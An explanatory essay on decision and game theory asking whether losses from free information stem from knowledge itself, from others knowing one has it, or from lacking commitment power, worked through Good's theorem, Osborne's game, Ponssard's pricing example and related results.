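# Do losses from free information come from knowledge itself or from a lack of commitment power?

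## When does free information leave someone worse off?

In decision theory, information is free if learning it takes no money or time, requires giving up no opportunity, and does not itself change what the available acts would bring about. According to Good's theorem, someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by learning free information before choosing. The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967.

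Game theorists nevertheless know of games in which a player does worse because she has learned more. Philosophers have built similar cases around a predictor, an agent or process whose behaviour depends on an accurate forecast of what someone will choose. Each is an information loss, a case in which the agent's expected payoff, judged before the information arrives (ex ante), is lower with the free information than without it. Some people attribute the loss to the knowledge itself. Others argue that knowledge never harms anyone who can hide it or commit beforehand to what she will do with it, and they attribute the loss to being predictable and unable to commit.

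### A bet and a tip

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* uses the example of a gambler who can bet $1 at even money on a racehorse, Red Rum. She gains $1 if the horse wins and loses $1 if he doesn't. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives it. We can measure utility in dollars here if we assume that every dollar matters equally to her. If she gives Red Rum a 0.5 probability of winning, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = 0, the same as not betting.

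Now a tipster offers to forecast the race for free. Ahmed and Salow don't say how reliable he is, so suppose the gambler thinks he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and would put the horse's chance of winning at 0.8 after a win forecast and 0.2 after a loss forecast. She gets these numbers by conditionalisation, which means that when she learns a fact, her new probability for a hypothesis is her old probability for the hypothesis and the fact together, divided by her old probability for the fact. She began with 0.4 for "he forecasts a win and the horse wins" and 0.5 for "he forecasts a win", so her probability that the horse wins after a win forecast is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

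If the forecast is a win, the bet is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, and she takes it. If the forecast is a loss, the bet is worth −$0.60, and she declines. Each forecast has probability 0.5, so before she hears the tip, the informed choice is worth 0.5 × $0.60 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.30. The uninformed choice is worth nothing, so the value of the information is 30 cents, which is also the most she should pay for the tip.

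All of this holds in expectation, so the theorem is compatible with any amount of bad luck in individual races. In one race out of ten, the tipster will forecast a win, she will bet a dollar on it, and the horse will lose. With no tip and no bet, she would have kept that dollar.

The same choice can be laid out as a choice among policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might learn, and a constant policy assigns the same act to all of them. With two acts and two forecasts the gambler has four policies:

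| Policy | Value after a forecast win | Value after a forecast loss | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet either way | $0.60 | −$0.60 | 0 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only after a forecast win | $0.60 | 0 | $0.30 |
| Bet only after a forecast loss | 0 | −$0.60 | −$0.30 |

The two constant policies are worth exactly what the acts were worth before the tipster turned up.

### The proof

Write P(e) for the probability of a finding e, and V(a | e) for the expected utility of an act a by the probabilities the agent would hold after learning e. Before she learns anything, the value of an act is the average of its values across the possible findings, each weighted by its probability. Someone who chooses now therefore gets

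max over a of [ Σ P(e) · V(a | e) ],

the sum running over all the findings. Someone who learns first and chooses afterwards gets

Σ P(e) · [ max over a of V(a | e) ].

The top line is the maximum of an average, and the bottom line is an average of maxima. Let a* be the act that is best in the top line. Since a* is still available whatever the finding, the best act given that finding is at least as good as a*. This is true for every finding, so it is true for the weighted sum, and the bottom line is at least as large as the top one. It is strictly larger unless one act is best under every finding with positive probability. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that may set taxes State by State. If every State gets the regime that leaves its residents with the most income, the national total cannot be lower than it would be under the best uniform regime.

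Frank Ramsey reached this result in the 1920s in a two-page note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, which was first published posthumously (Ramsey 1990). He plotted the value of the best available choice against the agent's probability for an unknown proposition and showed that the curve bends upward. A finding moves the agent to one of two points on either side of her present probability, and the straight line between those points lies above the curve. The gambler's curve is flat at zero up to 0.5 and then climbs to $1 at certainty. The tip moves her from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, where the best choice is worth 0 or $0.60. The halfway point between those values is $0.30, compared with 0 before the tip. If she had started at 0.25 and a weaker tip could only have moved her to 0.1 or 0.4, she would have stayed on the flat part and declined the bet either way, so the tip would have been worth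 nothing but done no harm.

Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that John Maynard Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On that view, a probability correctly worked out from little evidence is as correct as one worked out from a lot. The philosopher A. J. Ayer objected in 1957 that the view cannot explain why anybody should prefer the probability based on more evidence, a matter Keynes had found "highly perplexing" in 1921. Good replied to Ayer in a three-page note in 1967, arguing that a coherent agent expects to do better by acting on more evidence. Torsell finds closely related arguments in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Savage (1972) gives a proof and an informal argument in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. The present dispute grows out of the informal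 argument.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the later self conditionalises on what she learns and then maximises expected utility. Skyrms adds, in *The Value of Knowledge*, that the earlier self must be sure her later self will do both. For example, a prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to look.

The possible findings must also form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true and the agent learns which. She does not have to become certain of it, because Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that only shifts probabilities. But if the possible findings overlap, the sums in the proof no longer give the value of looking, and Ahmed and Salow build a counterexample using a clock face that nobody can read exactly.

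Finally, looking must not change the states of the world or the payoffs of the acts. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, so he can't use it later. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes another failure, in which a predictor fills two boxes differently for people she expects to look out of the window.

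Savage himself worried about borderline cases. He mentions the jealous spouse and the hypochondriac, and discusses at more length a sick man who already has the best medical care and could find out whether his illness is mortal. The man knows himself well enough to foresee that he can live fairly cheerfully while fearing death, but that being certain of it would be agony. Savage is inclined to admire him for not asking, and to say that the information only seems free, because it psychologically harms the person who receives it. He concedes that this reading may look forced, but it does at least separate these cases from the disputed ones, where hearing the news is painless and the loss comes from what somebody does afterwards.

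### "Free to ignore the observation"

Savage's informal argument runs through policies, which he calls derived acts. His example is a shopper deciding how many pounds of grapes to buy, from none to three, who thinks the grapes may be poor, fair or excellent. Without tasting them, her best choice is one pound, worth 1 utile (his unit of utility). Then the grocer lets her try a few, and the tasting can come out in five ways. Savage has her state in advance how much she will buy in each of the five cases, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 policies. The best of them is to buy nothing after the worst result, one pound after either of the next two, then two pounds, then three. It is worth about 1.26 utiles, so the tasting is worth 0.26. (Knowing the quality outright would bring her to 2 utiles.)

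The tasting can never have a negative value because four of the 1,024 policies are constant, and they match the four choices she had before. In Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation". He takes this to be the theory's version of the commonplace that knowledge is not a disadvantage.

Strictly, this argument is about choosing a policy, whereas a real shopper tastes a grape and then buys whatever now looks best. Savage can ignore the difference because the best policy in the grocery is to choose the act that looks best after each result, so a shopper who reconsiders after tasting does what the policy prescribes. Ahmed and Salow separate the two. They defend a weaker principle, Conditionality, on which a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. Its proof uses little more than the fact that adding options to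 a menu cannot make the best one worse. Conditionality doesn't require learning, since the agent could program a computer to place her bet according to a fact she will never find out. Deriving Good's theorem from it requires the further assumption that looking and then choosing amounts to choosing the best policy, which can be false.

Most people first encounter harmful free information in games. The game theorist Martin Osborne has a two-player game in which learning the state of the world lowers a player's payoff. In a textbook remark that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Osborne explains that a lone decision maker has Savage's freedom to ignore information, whereas a player may be worse off if the other players know she has it. Wheeler calls this the received view and disputes only the part about lone decision makers.

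That explanation is incomplete, though. A player in a game is also free to ignore what she knows, in the sense that no rule forbids it. But she may be unable to make herself ignore it, or to convince others that she will keep a promise to do so.

The free racing tip can leave the gambler worse off if the person taking the other side of her bet knows she has heard it. Suppose she gets 5 cents' worth of fun from having money on a race. A bookmaker, who also gives Red Rum a 0.5 chance, must decide whether to accept an even-money bet from her without knowing what the tipster forecast. He accepts as long as he does not expect to lose money. If there is no tip, he accepts, she bets, and the race is worth 5 cents to her. If he knows she has heard the tip, he can infer that she will bet only if the tipster forecast a win, in which case he would lose 30 cents on average. He therefore refuses the bet,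 and she is 5 cents worse off than she would have been without the tip.

She could tell the bookmaker that she will ignore the tip and bet either way. If that were true, he would break even and have no reason to refuse. But if the tip predicts a loss, the bet has an expected cost of 60 cents and gives her only 5 cents of fun, so if she maximises expected utility then, she will keep her dollar. The theorem relies on her later self making the best use of what she has learned, which is also why she can't ignore the tip. Even if she had the resolve to go through with the bet, the bookmaker would still have to believe her. Savage's shopper doesn't have this problem, because the grapes taste the same whatever she intends.

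The bookmaker refused the bet because of what he expected the gambler to do. The tip did not change the race or the stakes. Wheeler reports a piece of lore among Bayesians that every apparent exception to Good's principle hides a cost of learning, which would mean that the tip was never free. This is partly right. For the gambler, the bookmaker's decision is part of the state of the world, and her hearing the tip changed it. One of the theorem's premises is therefore false here, so the case does not refute the theorem. But calling his refusal a cost of learning does not explain where the loss came from.

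There are three possible explanations for her loss. The first is that knowledge itself harmed her, since she would have had her 5 cents if she had never heard the tip. The second is that she was harmed by being openly informed, which means having information that others know one has. If the bookmaker had believed she had no tip, she could have expected 65 cents after a forecast win and nothing after a forecast loss, an average of 32.5 cents, which is far more than she gets without the tip. The third is that she lacked commitment power, the ability to bind oneself to a policy in advance and, where others must respond to the policy, to make it possible for them to know it. If she could have bound herself to bet on either forecast, and shown the bookmaker that she had, he would have taken the bet and she would have had her 5 cents despite hearing the tip. The example alone doesn't show which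 explanation is right, because each of these changes would have prevented her loss.

Commitment power usually comes from a commitment device, which is something outside the later choice, such as a contract, a penalty or a machine, that makes the agent follow her earlier policy. Some decision theorists look for it in the agent instead. Updatelessness means choosing the act prescribed by the policy that was best ex ante, even when another act looks better after learning. If the best policy was to bet regardless of the tipster's forecast, an updateless gambler bets her dollar even after hearing him forecast a loss. This leaves open how the bookmaker could know that she is updateless.

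## Does knowledge hurt, or being known to have it?

When the gambler heard the tip, the bookmaker also learned that she had heard it. To find out whether the loss came from her knowledge or the bookmaker's, we need a case where one can change without the other. Osborne's game, which Wheeler reproduces in full, is small enough that we can work out every combination.

### Osborne's game

There are two states of the world, ω1 and ω2, and both players give each state a probability of one half. Player 1 chooses T or B, and Player 2 chooses L, M or R, without seeing each other's choice. Some of the payoffs depend on a number ε, which can be anything up to one half. With ε = 0.1 the payoffs are as follows, Player 1's first:

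| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ω1, Player 1 plays T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State ω1, Player 1 plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State ω2, Player 1 plays T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State ω2, Player 1 plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

L is the safe act for Player 2 because it gives her the same payoff in both states. R is a gamble on ω1, and M is a gamble on ω2. Player 1 does well by playing B only if Player 2 plays L.

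Suppose neither player knows the state. If he plays B, L gives her 2, while a gamble gives her 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5. If he plays T, L gives her 0.2 and a gamble gives her 0.15 on average. She therefore plays L whatever she expects him to do. He can work this out, so he plays B, which gives them 2 each, rather than T, which would give him 1. B and L form the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

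Suppose Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows that she has, though he doesn't learn the state himself. She can pick the winning gamble every time, R in ω1 and M in ω2. That gives her 3 if he plays B and 0.3 if he plays T, more than L gives her in both cases. He knows she will never play L, so B would give him nothing, and he plays T. She gets 0.3 and he gets 1, so both are worse off than when she didn't know the state.

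In a third case, she learns the state but Player 1 still believes that she hasn't. He plays B, as he did when she was ignorant, and she gets 3.

There is a fourth combination too, in which he believes that she knows the state and she doesn't. He plays T, she plays L, and she gets 0.2. Her payoffs in all four cases are:

| | Player 1 believes she is ignorant and plays B | Player 1 believes she is informed and plays T |
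|---|---|---|
| She is ignorant | 2 | 0.2 |
| She is informed | 3 | 0.3 |

She does better with the knowledge than without it in each column, but worse in each row if he believes she has it. She therefore does worst when he believes she has the knowledge and she doesn't. The information loss is the drop from 2 to 0.3, which combines a small gain from knowing the state with a large loss from his change of belief.

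Player 1 may also be unsure whether she is informed. Let r be the probability he assigns to her being informed. T gives him 1 in either case. B gives him 2 if she is ignorant and 0 if she is informed, for an expected payoff of 2(1 − r), so he prefers B when r is below one half. At r = 0.4 he plays B, and she gets 3 if she is informed and 2 if she isn't. At r = 0.6 he plays T, and she gets 0.3 or 0.2. At exactly one half he is indifferent. Whichever action he plays, she gets 50% more if she knows the state, so becoming informed can hurt her only if it raises r enough to move him from B to T.

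### Two games or one?

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual way game theorists describe such losses is untenable. They compare the equilibria of two separate games, one in which the player is ignorant and one in which she is informed, and observe that her payoff is lower in the second. Neyman says that one must instead embed both situations in a single compounded game of incomplete information, and he shows that a player is then no worse off in equilibrium when only her information becomes finer.

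In the version of Osborne's game with the probability r, chance decides whether Player 2 learns the state, and only she finds out whether she has. Player 1 can't tell an informed Player 2 from an ignorant one, so he has to treat them alike. She can therefore take his strategy as fixed, just as Savage's shopper could take the quality of the grapes as fixed. An informed Player 2 could always copy what an ignorant one does, so she can't do worse.

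On this view, Player 1 also learns something in Osborne's original case, namely that Player 2 knows the state, so it is wrong to say that only Player 2's information changed.

Comparing the two games is still useful, even though this account explains well where the loss comes from. If somebody offers to tell Player 2 the state in front of Player 1, she should refuse, because she gets 2 if she refuses and 0.3 if she accepts. She needs the equilibria of both games to see that. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) compare competing firms that differ only in how well informed they are. They distinguish this from finding the value of information to a given firm, which means comparing its profits in the equilibria of different games. They cite a result by Gal-Or in which a firm that moves first can be worse off for having information that the firm moving second can infer. Such a firm has good reason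 to turn the information down if its rival can see it do so.

### When the rival's behaviour is part of the state

A decision theorist can describe the same loss without mentioning equilibria. In *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, Ponssard (1974) considers a company that orders a market study. If its competitors hear about the study, they may change their behaviour. Decision theory usually assumes that a decision maker's strategies and the states of the world are independent. That assumption fails here because the competitors' strategies, like the bookmaker's decision, are part of the state of the world.

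Wheeler gives this diagnosis for Osborne's game and calls it act-state dependence. He cites Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld for a series of puzzles that depend on it. If we count Player 1's move as part of the state, Osborne's game has four states, since either B or T can go with ω1 or ω2. The comparisons of 3 with 2 and of 0.3 with 0.2 keep the probabilities of these four states fixed, as Good's theorem requires. But if Player 1 sees Player 2 look, the probability of B falls from 1 to 0.

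Act-state dependence need not lead to a loss, however. In Ponssard's own example, two firms set a price for a new product. The leader moves first and the follower sees the leader's price before choosing. The market is equally likely to be bad or good (Ponssard also treats other probabilities), and the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Follower prices low | Follower prices high |
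|---|---|---|
| Bad market, leader prices low | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Bad market, leader prices high | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Good market, leader prices low | 5, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Good market, leader prices high | 4, 5 | 7, 2 |

If neither firm knows whether the market is good or bad, the follower does best by setting the opposite price to the leader's, and the leader expects to get 3.5 whichever price it sets. If both firms know, they both price high in a bad market, where the leader gets 2, and low in a good one, where it gets 5. The leader again averages 3.5, so it gains nothing from a study whose result both firms see.

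Now suppose that only the leader sees the result, though the follower knows that the leader ordered the study. If the leader always priced low in a good market and high in a bad one, its price would reveal the result and it would again expect 3.5. Ponssard calculates that it should randomise, pricing low with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one. A low price then means a one in five chance that the market is bad, and a high price means a three in four chance. At exactly these probabilities, the follower is indifferent between its two prices. The leader expects 5 after pricing low, which happens 5 times in 11, and 3.25 after pricing high. Its average is about 4.05, so the study is worth about 0.55 to the leader, even though the follower knows about the study and adjusts. Ponssard remarks that the leader in a way knows too much, and has to put itself back into partial ignorance.

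Being informed can't hurt the leader here because the two firms' payoffs always add up to the same total in a given market, 6 in a bad one and 9 in a good one, so neither firm depends on the other's cooperation. An uninformed leader that prices low averages at least 3.5 however the follower replies. An informed leader can still do the same and guarantee itself that average, whatever the follower comes to believe.

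In Osborne's game, an ignorant Player 2 can guarantee herself only 0.2. She gets the other 1.8 only as long as Player 1 benefits from playing B. Being openly informed can lower a player's equilibrium payoff only if, while ignorant, she was getting more than she could guarantee herself.

### Secret, private and public information

Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, distinguish public, private and secret information. Information is public if both players receive it. It is private if only one player receives it and it is common knowledge who has it. It is secret if only one player receives it and that player knows the other is unaware of this. An openly informed player in Osborne's game therefore has private information in their sense, although in ordinary speech "private" suggests that nobody else knows the player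 has it.

They take the idea of secret information, and the game they apply it to, from Levine and Ponssard (1977), in *The values of information in some nonzero sum games*. Chance picks one of two games, and each player has an act that is best in the first game and another that is best in the second, whatever the other player does. Suppose the payoffs are 8, 5, 4 and 0, arranged like this, with the row player's first:

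| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, Top | 8, 8 | 5, 4 |
| Game 1, Bottom | 4, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Game 2, Top | 4, 4 | 0, 8 |
| Game 2, Bottom | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose both players know that the first game has a probability of 0.52. If neither learns which game they are in, they play Top and Left, because the first game is slightly more likely. If only the row player learns which game it is, and the column player knows that she has, she plays Top in the first game and Bottom in the second. Left would then give him 8 in the first game and 0 in the second, an average of 4.16. Right would give him 4 in the first and 5 in the second, an average of 4.48, so he switches to Right. If he doesn't suspect that she knows, he still plays Left.

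| Who knows which game it is | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.08 | 6.08 |
| Both players (public) | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| The row player, openly (private) | 5 | 4.48 |
| The row player, secretly (secret) | 8 | 4.16 |

Private information lowers the row player's payoff by 1.08, while secret information raises it by 1.92, the same pattern as in Osborne's game. But this time public information also helps her. In Osborne's game, telling Player 1 the state would have made no difference, since he would have played T anyway. Here the informed player could undo her loss by sharing what she knows, but she would need proof. In the second game she would like the column player to believe that they are in the first, because he would then play Left and she would get 8 instead of 5, so he has no reason to take her word for it.

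Wheeler sees the same difficulty in George Akerlof's used-car market. The dealer knows which cars are bad, and the customer, knowing this, may not buy at all for fear of paying a good-car price for a bad car. Dealers have dealt with this by certifying their cars and backing the certificates with warranties, which gives customers the information dealers have. Wheeler points out that making the dealers as ignorant as their customers would also restore the market.

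Teneketzis and Castanon are mainly interested in players who disagree about the odds without realising it. Suppose the two games are equally likely, but the row player thinks the first is slightly more likely and the column player thinks the second is. Each assumes that the other agrees. With no information they play Top and Right, which gives the row player 2.5 on average and the column player 6. If the column player then openly learns which game it is, the row player switches to Bottom, and the column player gets 5 and the row player 4.5. The informed player loses 1 and the uninformed player gains 2, whereas in Osborne's game both lost. As in Osborne's game, the informed player loses because of the row player's response, which here rests partly on a mistake about what the column player thinks.

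### Smart players who lose

An ability can have the same effect as a piece of information. In one example, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, round after round. Each player either cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 10. Each outcome becomes public with a probability of one half. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it if it becomes public that they defected against someone in good standing. Players cooperate with those in good standing and defect against the rest.

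Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth 0.7 times the same payoff now. A player who defects against someone in good standing gains 1 immediately but has a 50% chance of losing 2 in every later round. The expected loss has a present value of about 2.33, which exceeds the gain, so he cooperates.

Now suppose there are also smart players, who can predict which outcomes will become public, perhaps because they have spotted a pattern in the random number generator that decides this. They defect whenever the outcome will stay hidden, since they can do so safely. If everybody knows who they are, an ordinary player who meets one expects defection half the time. On average, he would lose 4 by cooperating and gain 1.5 by defecting. His good standing is worth at most 2.33, less than the difference of 5.5, so he defects. Ordinary players therefore treat all smart players as if they were in bad standing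 from the start.

If one player in ten is smart, an ordinary player averages 1.8 a round, because he gets 2 from each of the other ordinary players. A smart player gets nothing from ordinary players and at most 1 on average from other smart players, since smart players defect against each other whenever the outcome will stay hidden. He therefore averages no more than 0.1. But a lone smart player whom everyone mistook for an ordinary one would average 2.5, getting 2 in the public rounds and 3 in the hidden ones.

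One could object that these players suffer only from being known to be smart. If that were usual among our ancestors, we would expect people to have evolved many ways of hiding their intelligence. But someone who wants to pass for stupid has to act stupidly whenever anyone is watching, even when acting cleverly would benefit them. In a small tribe with a lot of gossip, that is nearly all the time, so hiding intelligence would remove most of its benefit. How much benefit is lost depends on the ability. Predicting which rounds will stay hidden is useful only in those rounds, so hiding this ability sacrifices nothing. General intelligence is useful in public too, and hiding it may sacrifice so much that a person would do better without it. Even then, a stupid person with a reputation for cleverness would get the same bad treatment as a clever one, with none of the advantages.

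### Unobserved looking

Player 2 does no better by learning the state secretly than by learning it openly. Suppose she has an envelope with the state written inside, which she can open for free without Player 1 noticing, and he knows this. Whatever he plays, she gains by opening it, because 3 is more than 2 and 0.3 is more than 0.2. He can work that out too, so he is certain that she has looked, and he plays T. She gets 0.3, the same as if she had opened the envelope in front of him.

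She can't improve on this by leaving it shut. If Player 1 doesn't see that she has left it shut, he still plays T, and she gets 0.2. So she could get 3 only because he was wrong about her. To keep that payoff, she would have to hide her opportunity to learn as well as her knowledge, and people often know about each other's opportunities. Email users know about the blind-copy field, for example, so a message with a single visible recipient doesn't prove that nobody else received it.

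This is a serious problem for the claim that knowledge never harms anyone who can hide it. The claim holds for someone who can keep others from suspecting that she has the knowledge, but not for a player whose rival understands her situation. Game theorists normally assume that players understand each other's situations.

Player 2 gets only 0.3 when looking is free, and she would do better if it were expensive. Suppose opening the envelope costs her some amount, in the same units as the payoffs, and Player 1 knows the price but can't see whether she pays it. Looking gains her at most 1, so at any price above 1 she leaves the envelope shut. Player 1 knows this and plays B, which gives her 2. At a price of 0.5, both players must randomize. She opens the envelope half the time, he plays B four times in nine, and her average payoff is 1, net of what she pays to look. At prices between 0.1 and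 1, her average payoff is twice the price.

If the information is free, she needs a way to prove that she hasn't looked. She could hand Player 1 the envelope still sealed, or let him watch her turn the offer down. He has to see the proof before he chooses, and it has to rule out her looking afterwards. She would also get 2 by binding herself to play L where he can see it.

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested in the laboratory whether people understand this. They showed each pair of participants two games, one of which the pair would play. Each participant chose whether to learn, at no cost, which game it was. They told the other participant about this choice before play began. The experiment used three environments: two games of common interest, two of conflicting interest, and one of each. They made comparisons both between participants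 and within the same participant.

Participants recognised that free information can have a negative value when another person is involved, and in particular that declining it can lead the other player to cooperate more. Their tendency to decline was also consistent with what the theory predicts for rational players. A general dislike of knowing things would not by itself explain this consistency.

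In this design, though, the other player always heard about the choice, so nobody could look in secret. A version with hidden choices would test directly whether people avoid the knowledge or being known to have it. If rational participants played Osborne's game in that version, every Player 2 would look, and every Player 1 would expect this and play T.

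## Does the power to commit remove the loss?

In Osborne's game, Player 2 gets a payoff of 2 when neither player knows the state of the world, but only 0.3 when she knows it and Player 1 knows that she does. Publicly committing to the safe act L would restore her payoff to 2, but she can get more than that by committing to a policy that uses her knowledge.

Suppose she commits to tossing a coin and playing L on heads and the winning gamble on tails. Player 1 gets 1 if he plays T. If he plays B, he gets 2 when she plays L and 0 when she gambles, which also averages 1, so he is willing to play B. She then gets 2 half the time and 3 half the time, or 2.5 on average. (Since he is only indifferent, she may have to play L slightly more than half the time to make sure he plays B.) No other policy gives her more, because he won't play B unless she plays L at least half the time, and if he plays T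 she gets at most 0.3.

The same power to commit would not help a Player 2 who didn't know the state. She too would have to play L at least half the time, and her gambles would yield only 1.5 on average, so she would do best to always play L.

| | She can't commit | She can commit publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the state | 2 | 2 |
| She openly knows the state | 0.3 | up to 2.5 |

Learning the state costs her 1.7 if she can't commit and gains her up to 0.5 if she can.

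### The general argument

Take any agent who can commit publicly before the others choose. If she is going to learn nothing, she can commit only to an act. If she is going to learn something, she can commit to any policy, including the constant ones. Write w(a) for what she expects from committing to act a in ignorance, and W(f) for what she expects, ex ante, from committing to policy f, given how everyone else will respond. Suppose that for every act a, the policy "a whatever I learn" is worth exactly w(a). Then

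max over f of W(f) ≥ max over a of w(a),

because every number on the right also appears on the left.

Commitment power doesn't hurt an ignorant agent either, since she can commit to what she would have done anyway. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) cites this as a known result for two-player games, on the usual assumption that the other player breaks ties in the agent's favour. So an informed agent with commitment power does at least as well as an ignorant agent without it.

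The argument rests on the supposition about constant policies. The others must respond to someone who has committed to a constant policy exactly as they would respond to an ignorant person doing the same thing. Player 1 does, because he only cares which act Player 2 plays. Good's theorem needs something stronger, namely that his behaviour doesn't depend on her looking at all. Here it can depend on her policy in any way whatever. (If several agents commit at once, they can't all be responding to each other's policies, and the argument no longer settles the matter.)

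Ahmed and Salow use the same argument, for a lone decision maker, to prove Conditionality, their principle about letting one's act depend on the answer to a question. Suppose someone must bet on heads or tails, and can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. She now has four options instead of two: heads either way, tails either way, heads if it rains and tails if not, or the reverse. The first two are the original bets, so the best of the four is at least as good as the better of the original two. The proof requires only that her preferences be orderly enough for numbers to represent them, so she need not maximise expected utility.

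They need two more premises to get from there to Good's theorem. The first, Questions, is that any observation gives the complete answer to some question one could have specified beforehand. The second, Equivalence, is that for a rational agent, learning the answer and then choosing leads to the same outcome as choosing among the policies. Each can fail even for someone who faces no other agent, because of inexact observations or unusual preferences. Neither problem applies to Player 2, who learns precisely which state is actual and maximises expected utility. Equivalence fails for her because Player 1 anticipates what she will choose after learning. She gets 0.3 if she learns and then chooses, but up to 2.5 if she publicly chooses a policy.

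The proof of Conditionality uses a single measure of value for both menus, so an option has to be worth the same whether or not the agent had the others. That assumption can fail in a game. Suppose Player 2 never learns the state, but owns a machine that reads it and plays for her by whatever rule she sets. If Player 1 knows about the machine but can't see the setting, he expects her to set it to play the winning gamble, and she gets 0.3. She would be better off without the machine, even though it never tells her anything. If he can see the setting, she gets up to 2.5.

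### More knowledge, more options

The machine and the knowledge do the same damage because they are equivalent in a game. An ignorant Player 2 has three strategies. An informed one has nine, since she can pick any of three acts in each of two states. In general, more information gives a player more strategies. Gossner (2010) proves the converse in *Ability and knowledge*. For any two games in which some players have more strategies in the second than in the first, there are two games of incomplete information, with the same strategies and payoffs as the original pair, in which those players know more in the second.

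Losses from information are therefore a special case of a familiar kind of loss, in which someone does worse with an extra option because others expect her to use it. Thomas Schelling made such cases famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the standard example, an army with a bridge behind it is attacked because the enemy expects it to retreat. The army can prevent the attack by burning the bridge. Player 2 similarly gives up eight of her nine strategies when she commits to L, and Player 1 responds by playing B.

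Gossner's equivalence concerns what a game theorist can represent. In practice, an army can burn a bridge and Player 2 could smash her machine, but people can't forget things at will. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, make this point about a game with an "oracle", a third party who can tell player A what player B has chosen. B either picks one of two acts or opts out. If A picks the matching act, A gets 4 and B loses 1. If A picks the other act, A gets nothing and B gets 2. If B opts out, both get nothing.

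Without the oracle, both players pick at random, and the expected payoffs are 2 for A and one half for B. If the oracle always tells A what B has chosen, B would be sure to lose by playing, so B opts out and both get nothing. Young and Belmonte observe that A would like to be able to commit to ignoring the oracle.

That would bring A back to 2, but A, like Player 2, can make a better commitment. If A promises to match B's act only two times in three, B breaks even by playing, and A gets two thirds of 4, or about 2.67. An oracle that answers only one time in three would have the same effect, because A would have to guess the rest of the time and would match two times in three overall. A could therefore get the benefit of commitment just by receiving less information, if somebody else controlled how much.

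### Blurring the view

Whitmeyer (2020), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, shows that this substitution works in a large class of communication games. In these games, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message, and a receiver sees it and acts. He calls a game simple if the receiver cares about the message only for what it reveals.

In his example, a chief operating officer must decide whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. She gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable, and she can see whether he invests in new equipment. He would rather invest if the branch is viable and not invest if it isn't, but keeping the branch open matters twice as much to him. If only the managers of viable branches invested, she would close every branch whose manager didn't. The manager of a branch that isn't viable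 would then invest to save it. So she learns nothing from whether he invests, and she keeps the branch open and is right two thirds of the time.

She could do better by committing to close only half of the branches that don't invest. The manager of a failing branch would get 2 by investing and staying open. By not investing he would get 3 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 2, so he is willing to be honest. She would then make the right decision for every viable branch and half of the failing ones, or 5/6 of the time. But without commitment power she can't keep to this plan, because once she sees that a branch hasn't invested, she knows it is failing and wants to close it.

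Whitmeyer's solution is to put a middle manager between them. If the branch invests, he reports "fine". If it doesn't, he reports "fine" half the time and "bad" half the time. After "fine", she thinks the branch is viable with probability 4/5 and keeps it open. After "bad", she closes it. She is again right 5/6 of the time and never has to do anything she would rather not do. Whitmeyer proves that in every simple game where the receiver has two actions, the best arrangement of this kind gives her as much as full commitment would.

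*In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) asks whether the receiver benefits from public information that arrives before the sender chooses a message. It compares her best equilibria with and without this information when she sees the messages directly and can't commit. In simple games with two states, the information never hurts her. If she has only two actions, it also never hurts her when there are at most three states, when there are at most two messages, or when the sender doesn't care which message he sends. Beyond those limits, the paper gives examples in which the information does hurt her, because what she learns can leave her in a game with much worse equilibria. But in simple games with two actions, the loss always disappears if she can choose how clearly she sees the messages.

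An example from outside the simple class shows how early information can do harm. A firm gains 10 by hiring an able applicant and loses 10 by hiring an incompetent one, and the two types are equally common. Applicants can choose to do a trial task that is worth 4 to the firm. The job is worth 5 to them, and the task costs an able applicant 2 and an incompetent one 8. Only able applicants do the task, and the firm hires those who do it. The firm gets 10 + 4 = 14 from an able applicant and nothing from an incompetent one, so it averages 7.

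Now a free public test reveals each applicant's ability beforehand. Able applicants know that the firm will want them anyway, so they skip the task, and the firm's average falls to 5. If the firm could commit to hiring nobody who skips the task, its average would return to 7.

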